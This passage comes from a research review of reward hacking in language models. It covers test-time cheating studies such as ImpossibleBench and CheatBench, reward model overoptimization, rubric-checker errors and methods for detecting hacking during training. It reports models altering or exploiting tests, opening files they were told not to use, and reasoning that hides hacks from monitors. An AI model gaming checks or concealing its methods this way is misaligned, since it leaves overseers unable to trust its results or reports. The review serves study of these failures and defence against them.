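The standard prompts didn't forbid reading other files, so some models may have treated this as allowed. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking in every model but did not eliminate it. Making the solution harder to find also reduced hacking. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always used the solution when the prompt gave its location, and never did when they had to look for it.

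Pressure did not have the same effect as difficulty. When Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be replaced if they lost, the hacking rate changed only slightly. Claude and Gemini even hacked less under greater pressure.

Researchers could also study pressure through models' internal states. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an internal signal associated with desperation that rises before reward hacking. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, as evidence that intervening on internal states can change how often a model hacks. Repeated failure may produce a desperation-like state more effectively than a threat in the prompt does, but the game experiments did not measure internal states.

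### Tasks that cannot be done honestly

Some experiments make tasks so hard that a model can't pass without cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the unit tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. In one task, a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test expects 3. Models were told to follow the description, so any program that passed the tests had cheated.

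How often a model cheats can vary widely even when honest work can never pass. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of altered tasks from SWE-bench, which involves repairing large software projects, but on only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which asks for short, self-contained programs. The models also had more tools in the SWE-bench tests, so task complexity may not explain the whole difference.

The instructions mattered at least as much. On another version of the LiveCodeBench tasks, a prompt that told GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, the option to hand the task to a human cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. Much of the cheating thus depended on whether the model had an acceptable way to give up. Giving models several attempts, with feedback on failed tests, raised average cheating only from 33% to 38%.

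Newer models also hack at different rates on different kinds of impossible task. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos Preview hacked on 37.5% of impossible coding problems and 13.3% of impossible tasks in a graphical interface. Telling the model not to hack lowered these rates to 20.0% and 3.8%.

These results are ambiguous because the instructions contradict the tests, and a model might change a test that it believes is broken. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses hard tasks that appear possible. One is a timed interview in which the model must factor a large number without writing code. In others, it must prove an open conjecture or design a protein. The files it can access contain clues to an answer that it isn't supposed to use.

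Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one run, Claude Opus 5 submitted seven protein designs, and the checker rejected them all. The model then found a colleague's design, wrote that it should not look at it, and opened the file in its next action.

Such cases fit the idea that failure leads to cheating, but CheatBench has no easier versions of the same tasks for comparison, and Phan and colleagues say the effect of difficulty still needs study. They did find that cheating in a chess task fell sharply when, instead of asking the model to beat the best chess algorithms, they asked it to show its chess ability against other players. This one-sentence change to the prompt made the goal sound more achievable, but also made it clearer that the model should play for itself.

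In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether other agents' failures encourage cheating. Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test that agents could pass only by breaking a rule. In one experiment, no agent cheated when the record of its teammates' work was empty, but 14% did after seeing six teammates' honest code fail, which was evidence that honest work would not pass.

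Information about the reward had a larger effect. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents faced an impossible test under two conditions that differed only in the stated consequence of passing. When the record was empty, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

### Too hard and too easy

These experiments and those in earlier sections use several meanings of "hard", and the exploits earned different amounts.

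| Experiment | What made the task hard | What the exploit earned |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, coding | a low initial success rate | as much as a correct solution |
| Lyu and colleagues | a low initial success rate | as much as a correct answer |
| Wu and Tang | a limit on how many correct solutions counted | as much as a correct solution |
| Prime Intellect, strict task | a list of requirements that almost no response met in full | a bonus on top of the task score |
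| Prime Intellect, rule against "v" | a cap on how far the task score could rise | a bonus on top of the task score |
| Roth and colleagues | fewer guesses or longer puzzles | an easier win, with no training |
| Zhong and colleagues | tests that honest work could not pass | a pass, with no training |

A task's initial success rate doesn't show how much the policy will improve with training. A policy might start at 20% on two tasks, then reach 90% on one and stay at 20% on the other. On the first task, correct solutions become more common during training, which reduces a hack's advantage, while on the second the hack keeps its large advantage. None of these experiments compares two such tasks with the same exploit. Tasks with capped scores are a separate case, because most responses may already score close to the cap and differ little from one another.

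At test time, hacking depends on the model's predictions of whether an honest attempt will succeed and what a hack will achieve, and on whether it treats the hack as acceptable. There is no group average to compare a hack's reward with, so the test-time results support the general link between difficulty and hacking but can't confirm the explanation based on advantages.

Given these differences, the training results are mostly compatible. In every training design except the biography runs, hard tasks were associated with earlier or more frequent hacking, because honest responses seldom earned enough reward to compete with the exploit. Saturated tasks carry a risk only when the exploit can add to a full score, as the word "silver" did. Falsely passing a saturated task adds no reward, which fits the absence of exploitation on Lyu and colleagues' easy problems.

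A judge that gives graded scores can encourage hacking on both hard and easy questions. A confident wrong answer may outscore an honest failed attempt on a hard question, and flattery may still raise the score of a correct answer on an easy one. Choosing questions of medium difficulty would reduce both effects at first, but it would not fix the flaws in the judge's scoring.

Difficulty also changes as the policy learns. *SimHack* (2026) trained models on coding tasks and found that putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many alternatives, possibly because correct responses were rarer on the hard problems that came later.

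As a model learns to solve more of a fixed set of problems, a false pass gives it less of an advantage. This might explain why the model never hacked in four of Wong and colleagues' easy runs, even after 800 steps. When hacking earns a bonus, the same progress only removes the competing reward signal, as in Prime Intellect's moderately difficult runs.

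## Does a stronger judge or a fuller rubric prevent hacking?

Using easier tasks doesn't fix a judge's flaws, so an alternative is to improve the judge. Researchers first measured how much this helps by studying reward models, which score responses and are trained on people's choices between them.

### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model picked the better response in 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices and then trained a policy against each one. The policy's gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

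To compare runs, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier a response has become, averaged over the trained policy's responses. If its typical responses are 1,000 times likelier than before, the KL divergence is about 6.9. With d as the square root of this number, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

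gold score = d(α − β log d)

The untrained policy scores zero. A larger α means faster improvement early on, and a larger β means further optimization erodes quality sooner. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at log d = α/β − 1.

Larger reward models had a smaller β but about the same α. A better judge therefore hardly sped up early progress, but it let the policy move further and reach a higher peak before quality declined. Because the distance to the peak grows exponentially with α/β, even a modest drop in β can postpone the decline considerably. According to the formula, quality still eventually declines for any β above zero.

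More preference data also helped, although reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty on KL divergence only had the effect of stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the trends may not hold for more capable models.

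*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They treat optimization as picking the best of many responses whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m responses tends to lie about σ√(2 log m) above the average, and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. This leads to an upper limit on the average gain:

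gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM rises from 1,000 to a million, the limit set by the data rises only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. Developers should therefore let the policy move further as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gains. However, these experiments selected or reweighted a fixed model's responses rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning.

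### Weak and strong rubric checkers

A rubric replaces one overall score with many narrower judgments. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested how much the checker's quality matters when a policy trains on those judgments. The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the weak checker and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one.

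Every 25 training steps, a panel of three outside judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to grade responses to 300 test prompts in each field. The panel's grades did not affect training. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at each criterion that the checker marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier, and counted the new credit as wrong if all three judges rejected it.

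| | Medical, weak checker | Medical, strong checker | Science, weak checker | Science, strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrong credits, as a share of all judgments before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Wrong credits, as a share of new credits during training | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
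| Growth in response length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

With the weak checker, the training reward rose while the panel's reward leveled off. On the medical prompts, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong checker, the two rewards rose together. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel rewards than the smaller policy, but their share of wrong new credits under the weak checker rose just as much.

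That share overstates how much hacking the policy learned. An unreliable checker gives some new credits wrongly by chance in each new response, and these make up more of the total once real improvements become rare. The scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, are better evidence. Under the weak checker, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. Under the strong checker, it peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By this measure, even training with the weak checker improved the policy overall. Each configuration had only one training run.

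The strong checker's advantage over the weak one may also be smaller than its agreement with the panel suggests. On a separate set of responses labeled by human experts, the strong checker and the panel judges scored near 80 out of 100 for accuracy against the experts' labels. The weak checker scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. This gap of four to six points is much smaller than the gap in agreement with the panel, perhaps because the strong checker and the panel share some tendencies that the experts don't.

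A stronger training judge may also lead the policy to exploits that work on the outside judge. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the outside (gold) judge, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

### How checkers give wrong credit

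Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each of 53,447 wrong credits, then grouped the descriptions. One of their medical criteria illustrates the groups. It requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

In 36% of cases, the checker accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, for example by comparing the two volumes but omitting the dilution. In another 35%, it gave credit for a claim that the response only implied or made without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic, such as a remark that pregnancy changes the blood.

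The weak checker made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Both checkers already had instructions in the grading prompt to reject a criterion unless the response met every part of it, so clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent the most common error.

### When the rubric leaves things out

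A checker can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric omits something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical prompts under the strong checker. The panel's three judge models picked the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but picked the original on 78.4% without it.

The judges without a rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

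| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Adding a sentence can therefore easily raise a response's score and rarely lowers it. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the share of safety-disclaimer criteria that responses met rose from 26% to 60%.

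Longer responses also contained more false claims. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to include more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy apparently made more mistakes mostly because it made more claims.

In the comparison without a rubric, however, the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response, and to rate conciseness before giving an overall score. These instructions in effect formed a short rubric that penalized the changes training had caused. No human readers compared the full responses. The lower factual score is harder to dismiss, since the instructions tied that scale to the number of incorrect claims.

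A stronger checker reduced the damage. On medical prompts, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak checker and 0.95 under the strong one. On science prompts, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak checker and 0.31 under the strong one.

A fuller rubric might close the remaining gap, depending on what it adds. Requiring more facts would reward even longer responses, while penalizing errors and padding could counteract this. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a rubric with such penalties. They found a smaller overall decline, 0.24 points, on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is on things to avoid. But the policy wasn't trained on those rubrics either, so the difference comes from the prompts and doesn't show that balanced rubrics help.

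A rubric's content can matter even when its length does not change much. In one study surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they did not.

### The self-internalization gap

Three frontier judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that uses only the policy and the rubrics. At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric and writes ten responses to each prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds these same responses with the rubric and without it:

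self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy's ordinary responses have become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric.

This comparison is useful because the policy can follow a rubric it sees much better than it can guess one. During training with the weak checker, the panel scored responses to medical prompts between 0.75 and 0.83 when the policy wrote them with the rubric, and never above 0.38 when it wrote them without. Responses written without the rubric should move closer to those written with it as long as the policy is learning to satisfy the rubric, and should stop moving closer if it learns tricks that only fool the checker.

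In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that rise during training will correlate anyway, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. Under the weak checkers, the gap and the panel's reward both peaked in the middle of training, no more than 100 steps apart, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it.

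The benefit in these runs was small. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training reward's peak. The gap also can't measure what a rubric omits, because the comparison responses follow the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong checker, the gap kept moving toward zero until the end, although judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

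### Why random errors average out

The weak checker gave wrong credit in 10% to 20% of its judgments before training. A policy can tolerate even higher error rates if the errors follow no pattern. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems scored by unit tests, and deliberately corrupted the results. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a group of responses.

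Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its normal size. At 20% noise, the average keeps its sign and 60% of its size, and at 50% it is zero.

Without noise, the policy scored 0.890 on held-out problems. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than 0.01, though the confidence interval at 20% allows a drop of almost 0.03. Noise of 30% lowered it by 0.02, and 40% lowered it substantially. Errors that differed within a group of responses did more harm than errors shared by the whole group. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were flipped, 0.864 when all results for individual responses were flipped, and 0.854 when individual test results were flipped.

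Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so no particular kind of wrong answer kept earning a reward. Real judges repeat the same kinds of errors. If a judge accepts a random 5% of wrong answers, each kind of wrong answer passes only one time in 20. If it instead accepts exactly the 5% that begin with "Certainly", wrong answers with that opening always pass, and the policy can learn to use it.

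In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 64.3% with the "Certainly" trigger and 0.6% with the "python" trigger, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

A checker that makes more errors can be safer. Egashira and colleagues also tested checkers that accepted answers close to the correct one. Accuracy leveled off too early when the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer, but it could collapse when the checker accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors, but the policy probably learned from it to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

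The same distinction helps explain the curve Gao and colleagues found. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus unrelated, bell-shaped noise with the same spread as the true reward, half of any increase in the proxy is real on average. The policy then improves less than its score suggests but doesn't get worse. Since the gold score did fall, the reward models must have made errors that grew as the policy changed. For example, longer answers may be better among the responses the reward model learned from, but not once the policy writes much longer ones.

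Model judges usually make both random and repeatable errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with models that predicted the test results. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.487 before training and 0.900 with the real tests. They ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in both the number and the pattern of their errors, so the comparison can't separate the effects of number and pattern.

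### Judges that check every step

Another way to strengthen a judge is to have it check each step of a solution. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) built such process reward models for math by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on another model's assessments of individual steps. They then used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

The policy learned to exploit the judge within 50 to 100 steps. It attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The judge evaluated the appended solution and gave full reward, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. A judge that gave only a final verdict worked until about step 400 and then failed suddenly.

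A simple rule stopped this by rewarding a response only if it contained one answer section and one boxed answer, with nothing afterward. With this rule, training against the best process reward model gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six math benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training against the known correct answers. A model judge can therefore provide a better training signal than an exact answer check if developers close the loopholes the policy finds.

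Other exploits came from how Rahman and colleagues turned judgments of steps into a reward. One formula gave 40% of the reward for the fraction of steps that the judge marked as correct. A solution with one wrong step out of four gets three quarters of that 40%, but splitting the three correct steps into nine raises its share to nine tenths. The policy learned to pad its solutions this way, and one problem that had taken 19 steps early in training took 39 later. Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the policy put its whole solution into a single step.

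Accuracy on a fixed test again did not reliably predict which judge would work best, as with the fine-tuned math judge, which policies exploited more than the less accurate model it was tuned from. A process reward model that explained each verdict before giving it was slightly worse at finding errors than one that gave only verdicts (65.7 against 67.5 on a standard benchmark), but the policy it trained was more accurate (47.4% against 44.1%).

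### When the policy judges itself

Majority voting uses no outside judge. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the majority pushes the probability of the policy's most likely answer toward one, whether or not that answer is right. Majority voting can therefore make a policy more reliable on questions where its most likely answer is already correct, but it can't correct a wrong one.

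Rewards can look accurate even when the majority answers they are based on are mostly wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose three of 16 responses agree on a wrong answer and the other 13 give different wrong answers. The 13 rightly earn nothing, so 13 of the 16 rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the three wrong responses that agree.

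Majority voting often helps at first and then fails. When Rahman and colleagues tried it, accuracy initially kept pace with that from training on correct answers but collapsed after 150 steps, as the policy learned to give identical wrong answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar brief improvement followed by a fall to near zero.

A policy can end up giving the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter policy at step 846. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the policy correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel after deriving the right formula, and it earned full reward both times. The proof covers one prompt at a time and would allow a different answer to win out for each question.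 A single answer for all questions probably spreads more easily because the prompts share the policy's weights, as in the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen.

Rewarding confidence fails in a similar way. In *Co-rewarding*, a policy rewarded for being certain of its next token ended up repeating a few tokens until it reached the length limit. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes a larger study in which every self-generated reward collapsed on full-size training sets, even the most stable ones by about 1,000 steps.

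Easier questions help because the policy's most common answer is more often correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used only the easiest third of a large set of math problems. Hacking did not appear during three passes through this subset, and performance came close to that of ordinary training on the full set with correct answers. Choosing the problems by how often the policy's answers agreed, which requires no correct answers, worked about as well as choosing them by its success rate.

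*SeRL* (2025) supports the same approach. Its training method filters out questions with a very low or very high average reward. Without the filter, the reward kept rising, but accuracy on a standard math test dropped sharply after about 100 steps. However, filtering by agreement also keeps questions on which the policy consistently makes the same mistake.

Stopping early should preserve the initial gains in runs that improve before they collapse. But agreement keeps rising during the collapse, so the training reward can't be used to decide when to stop. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* argues more generally that the information available during training is usually not enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong.

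Developers therefore need some outside check, but it may not have to cover every question. In one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose the problems at random. In another study, a policy earned its majority-vote reward only when a formal proof confirmed the majority answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on the correct answers.

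## How can hacking be noticed before the scores reveal it?

A reward curve rises both when the policy improves and when it hacks. Suppose a checker accepts 50% of responses early in training, and 10% of those are false passes. Later it accepts 70%, and 40% of those are false passes. The reward has risen by 20 points, while the share of correct responses has fallen from 45% to 42%.

More detailed records don't solve this problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* considers a monitor that sees every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's weights and gradients, but has no other information about which responses are correct. The paper proves that such a monitor raises the alarm just as often when there is no hacking as when there is. For example, two companies could train the same policy with the same checker, which accepts answers rounded to the nearest whole number. If one company's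 customers are happy with rounded answers and the other's need two decimal places, only the second company's policy is hacking, but the training records are identical.

Practical monitors get around this by using outside knowledge. For example, anyone who reads an empty answer that a judge marked correct knows the judge was wrong. Detection methods differ mainly in where this knowledge comes from and how early it becomes useful.

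### Signals in the scores

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises developers to save every rollout and every component of its reward, because the total can hide changes in the components. In the translation runs by Ichihara and colleagues, the total score rose while translation quality fell. A drop in the main reward is a useful warning, though it can be harmless, for example when training moves on to harder tasks. A false pass doesn't cause this drop, because it raises the main reward.

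A second, stronger judge can catch false passes, as the outside panel did in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. But a gap between two scores doesn't always mean the policy has learned a trick. EleutherAI, a research group, tracked the gap between scores on weak and secure tests while training Qwen 3 models on exploitable coding problems. Across single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different training settings, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the responses behind it were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed. Reading a sample of these responses helps because a learned trick recurs across responses, whereas ordinary bugs vary.

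The gap can also be a late signal. In the CHERRL runs with planted judge biases, the gap reached the onset thresholds only once 16% to 24% of all responses earned the bonus.

Checking every response a second time takes many labels, so *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with groups that contain few accepted responses, where each false pass has the largest advantage. On an arithmetic coding puzzle, this method needed only 28% as many labels as a full audit and came within about two points of its accuracy. The self-internalization gap doesn't need a second judge, but it can't detect anything the rubric omits.

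If developers already suspect a particular feature, they can track how much it varies within each group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO can't reinforce a phrase that appears in every response to some prompts and in none to others, however common it is overall. The variance peaks late, as it did in the planted-word runs, so its rise is a more useful warning than its peak. For a feature that is equally likely on every prompt, the variance reaches 19% of its maximum when only 5% of responses contain the feature.

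To find an unknown exploit, developers can look for changes in vocabulary, although some of the planted words spread with almost no change to the rest of the text. Vocabulary also changes in healthy runs as the policy learns the task.

### An agent that searches the training log

Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language-model agent to find unknown exploits in the responses. They gave it the logs of the six CHERRL runs in which hacking had emerged. They removed the breakdown of the total score into rubric score and bonus, so the agent saw only the training step, prompt, response, rubric and total score. It could read responses, check for common biases, write Python analyses and keep a list of hypotheses.

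In one run on medical questions, the agent first sampled early, middle and late responses and found that many late ones ended by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. It then counted this phrase at several steps to find where it became common, sampled that stretch more densely, and reported step 91 as the onset, which exactly matched the reference. If no hypothesis survives the checks, the agent is supposed to finish without raising an alarm.

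Wang, Hao and colleagues compared two versions of the agent against Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and against simpler monitors that judged one response and its reasoning at a time. The table gives each detector's total error over the runs in which it found hacking. The third column counts only how far each estimate falls outside the range of onsets that different thresholds would give.

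| Detector | Total error, in steps | Error outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Reasoning monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
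| Reasoning monitor that also saw scores | 300 | 255 | 3 |

The best version's total of 120 steps is better than it looks, because 82 of them come from the run with the fixed layout. That layout spread so gradually that the agent's answer was still within the range of plausible onsets. The agent's procedure seems to help too, since the same Qwen model did worse inside Claude Code.

The reasoning monitors missed all three runs on medical questions. They may have done so because a friendly closing line is suspicious only once a large share of responses have acquired one. The comparison with the agent can't confirm this, because the monitors examined only 48 responses per run, three at each of 16 steps. They also cost about a sixteenth as much as the agent. In repeated tests on four runs, the monitor's reported onset typically varied by about 160 steps and the agent's by about 8.

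The agent dated the hacking after the fact, using the complete log, which included late responses in which the exploit was common. The results therefore don't show how early it would raise an alarm during training. Searching too little of the log also led to large errors. In a development run, a version with an older Qwen model compared only the first and last steps and dated the hacking to the last one, 515 steps too late.

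All six test runs contained hacking, so the experiment can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A run without hacking could easily look suspicious. If a policy learns to add a warning that patients need, the agent will find a new phrase spreading among high-scoring responses, just as it does with an exploit. The agent then has to judge whether the phrase improves the answers.

The agent can date the start of hacking accurately and still misidentify the exploit. On medical questions, one version dated the start of self-praise to within a step of the reference but described it as a formatting template. A developer acting on that description would have fixed the wrong flaw.

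### When the reasoning looks honest

Reading a policy's reasoning can reveal hacking only if the reasoning reflects how the policy reached its answer. Golechha and colleagues found that the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model misrepresented its hacks more often when they penalized drift from the starting model. This penalty, which some developers use to limit hacking, might therefore make hacking harder to see.

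Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose measuring effort instead. Their method, TRACE, assumes that an exploit takes less reasoning than doing the task. It cuts the policy's reasoning short at several points, forces an answer at each one, and calculates the average reward at that point. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. The area is about 0.9 for a policy that copies its answer and earns full reward after 10% of the reasoning, and about 0.2 for one that earns full reward only after 80%. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the starting policy's average.

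The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 models with four planted loopholes. In math, either the problem's ID number was the correct answer, or the checker accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution, or the checker accepted any program with the word "else". They identified real hacks by testing whether each response still succeeded without the loophole.

The main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector finds most hacks and raises few false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model that could copy the ID number, TRACE reached nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor leveled off near 0.7. When the prompt contained a programming solution, TRACE scored 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. Reasoning length didn't distinguish hacking models from honest ones, because a hacking model can write a long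 justification for an answer it already has.

TRACE can also help find a loophole nobody suspected. In one experiment, about a quarter of the training problems had the answer as their ID number. Wang, Joshi and colleagues sorted the responses into two clusters by their TRACE scores and asked a language model what distinguished the clusters, and it identified the ID numbers. The same procedure failed when they sorted the responses with the reasoning monitor.

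The method can miss hacks that don't require reasoning. A policy may guess the answer to a multiple-choice question at once, and one 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to hack its programming tasks without writing any reasoning. The method also misses later hacks if the starting policy already hacks, because that policy's average is already high. False alarms can come from a policy that keeps reasoning after it has solved an easy problem, or from one that has learned to solve problems faster. The researchers suggest using questions known to have no loophole to measure how much these behaviors inflate the results.

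All of these rewards came from rules. A bias toward flattery would probably be harder to detect with TRACE, because a policy can do all the work a question requires and then add a compliment. Answers forced early might earn the flattery bonus but not the reward for the missing content, so the curve would shift only slightly.

### What the policy knows before it hacks

A policy may also learn how a flawed test works before it uses that knowledge. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) call this ability PRIME in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained seven open-weight models with GRPO on programming problems, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for the main experiments. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set. This set had the same three holes that Golechha and colleagues used, and a complete set supplied the true reward. A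 program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete set and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same set of programs without test results. For each program, they asked the policy whether the program solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited test, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers received at least a 4.

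| Approximate step | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | Answers about correctness pass the threshold |
| 47 | Answers about what the tests accept pass the threshold |
| 100 | True reward peaks, with 49% of programs passing the complete tests |
| 103 | Explanations of how to exploit the tests pass the threshold |
| 124 | PRIME score reaches 0.35 |
| 164 | At least 25% of responses are hacks in two evaluations in a row |

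The PRIME score therefore rose about 40 steps before hacking became common. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe their own runs, but they report that the score also rose first with nearby thresholds. To test whether the score helps predict later hacking when the current hack rate is already known, they grouped 200 checkpoints by both measures. The table shows each group's hack rate 20 steps later.

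| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Medium PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A policy that rarely hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than one that already hacked often but had a low score. Within each row, though, a higher score may only mean that the checkpoint came later in training. These checkpoints came from runs where hacking later emerged, so the step number alone might have predicted it well.

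The true reward peaked around step 100 and then fell to 12%. A developer who ran the complete tests throughout training might have noticed this decline before the PRIME score reached 0.35, although a peak is clear only after several more steps. The advantage of the PRIME score is that it requires the complete tests only once, to select the fixed examples of hacks. After that, developers don't have to check new programs.

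Across model sizes, models with higher PRIME scores also hacked more often. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with a score of 0.10 and hacked in 8% of responses. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with a score of 0.62 and hacked in 48%, and the 14-billion-parameter model ended with 0.78 and hacked in 65%. But an instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest score, 0.82, and hacked in only 48% of responses.

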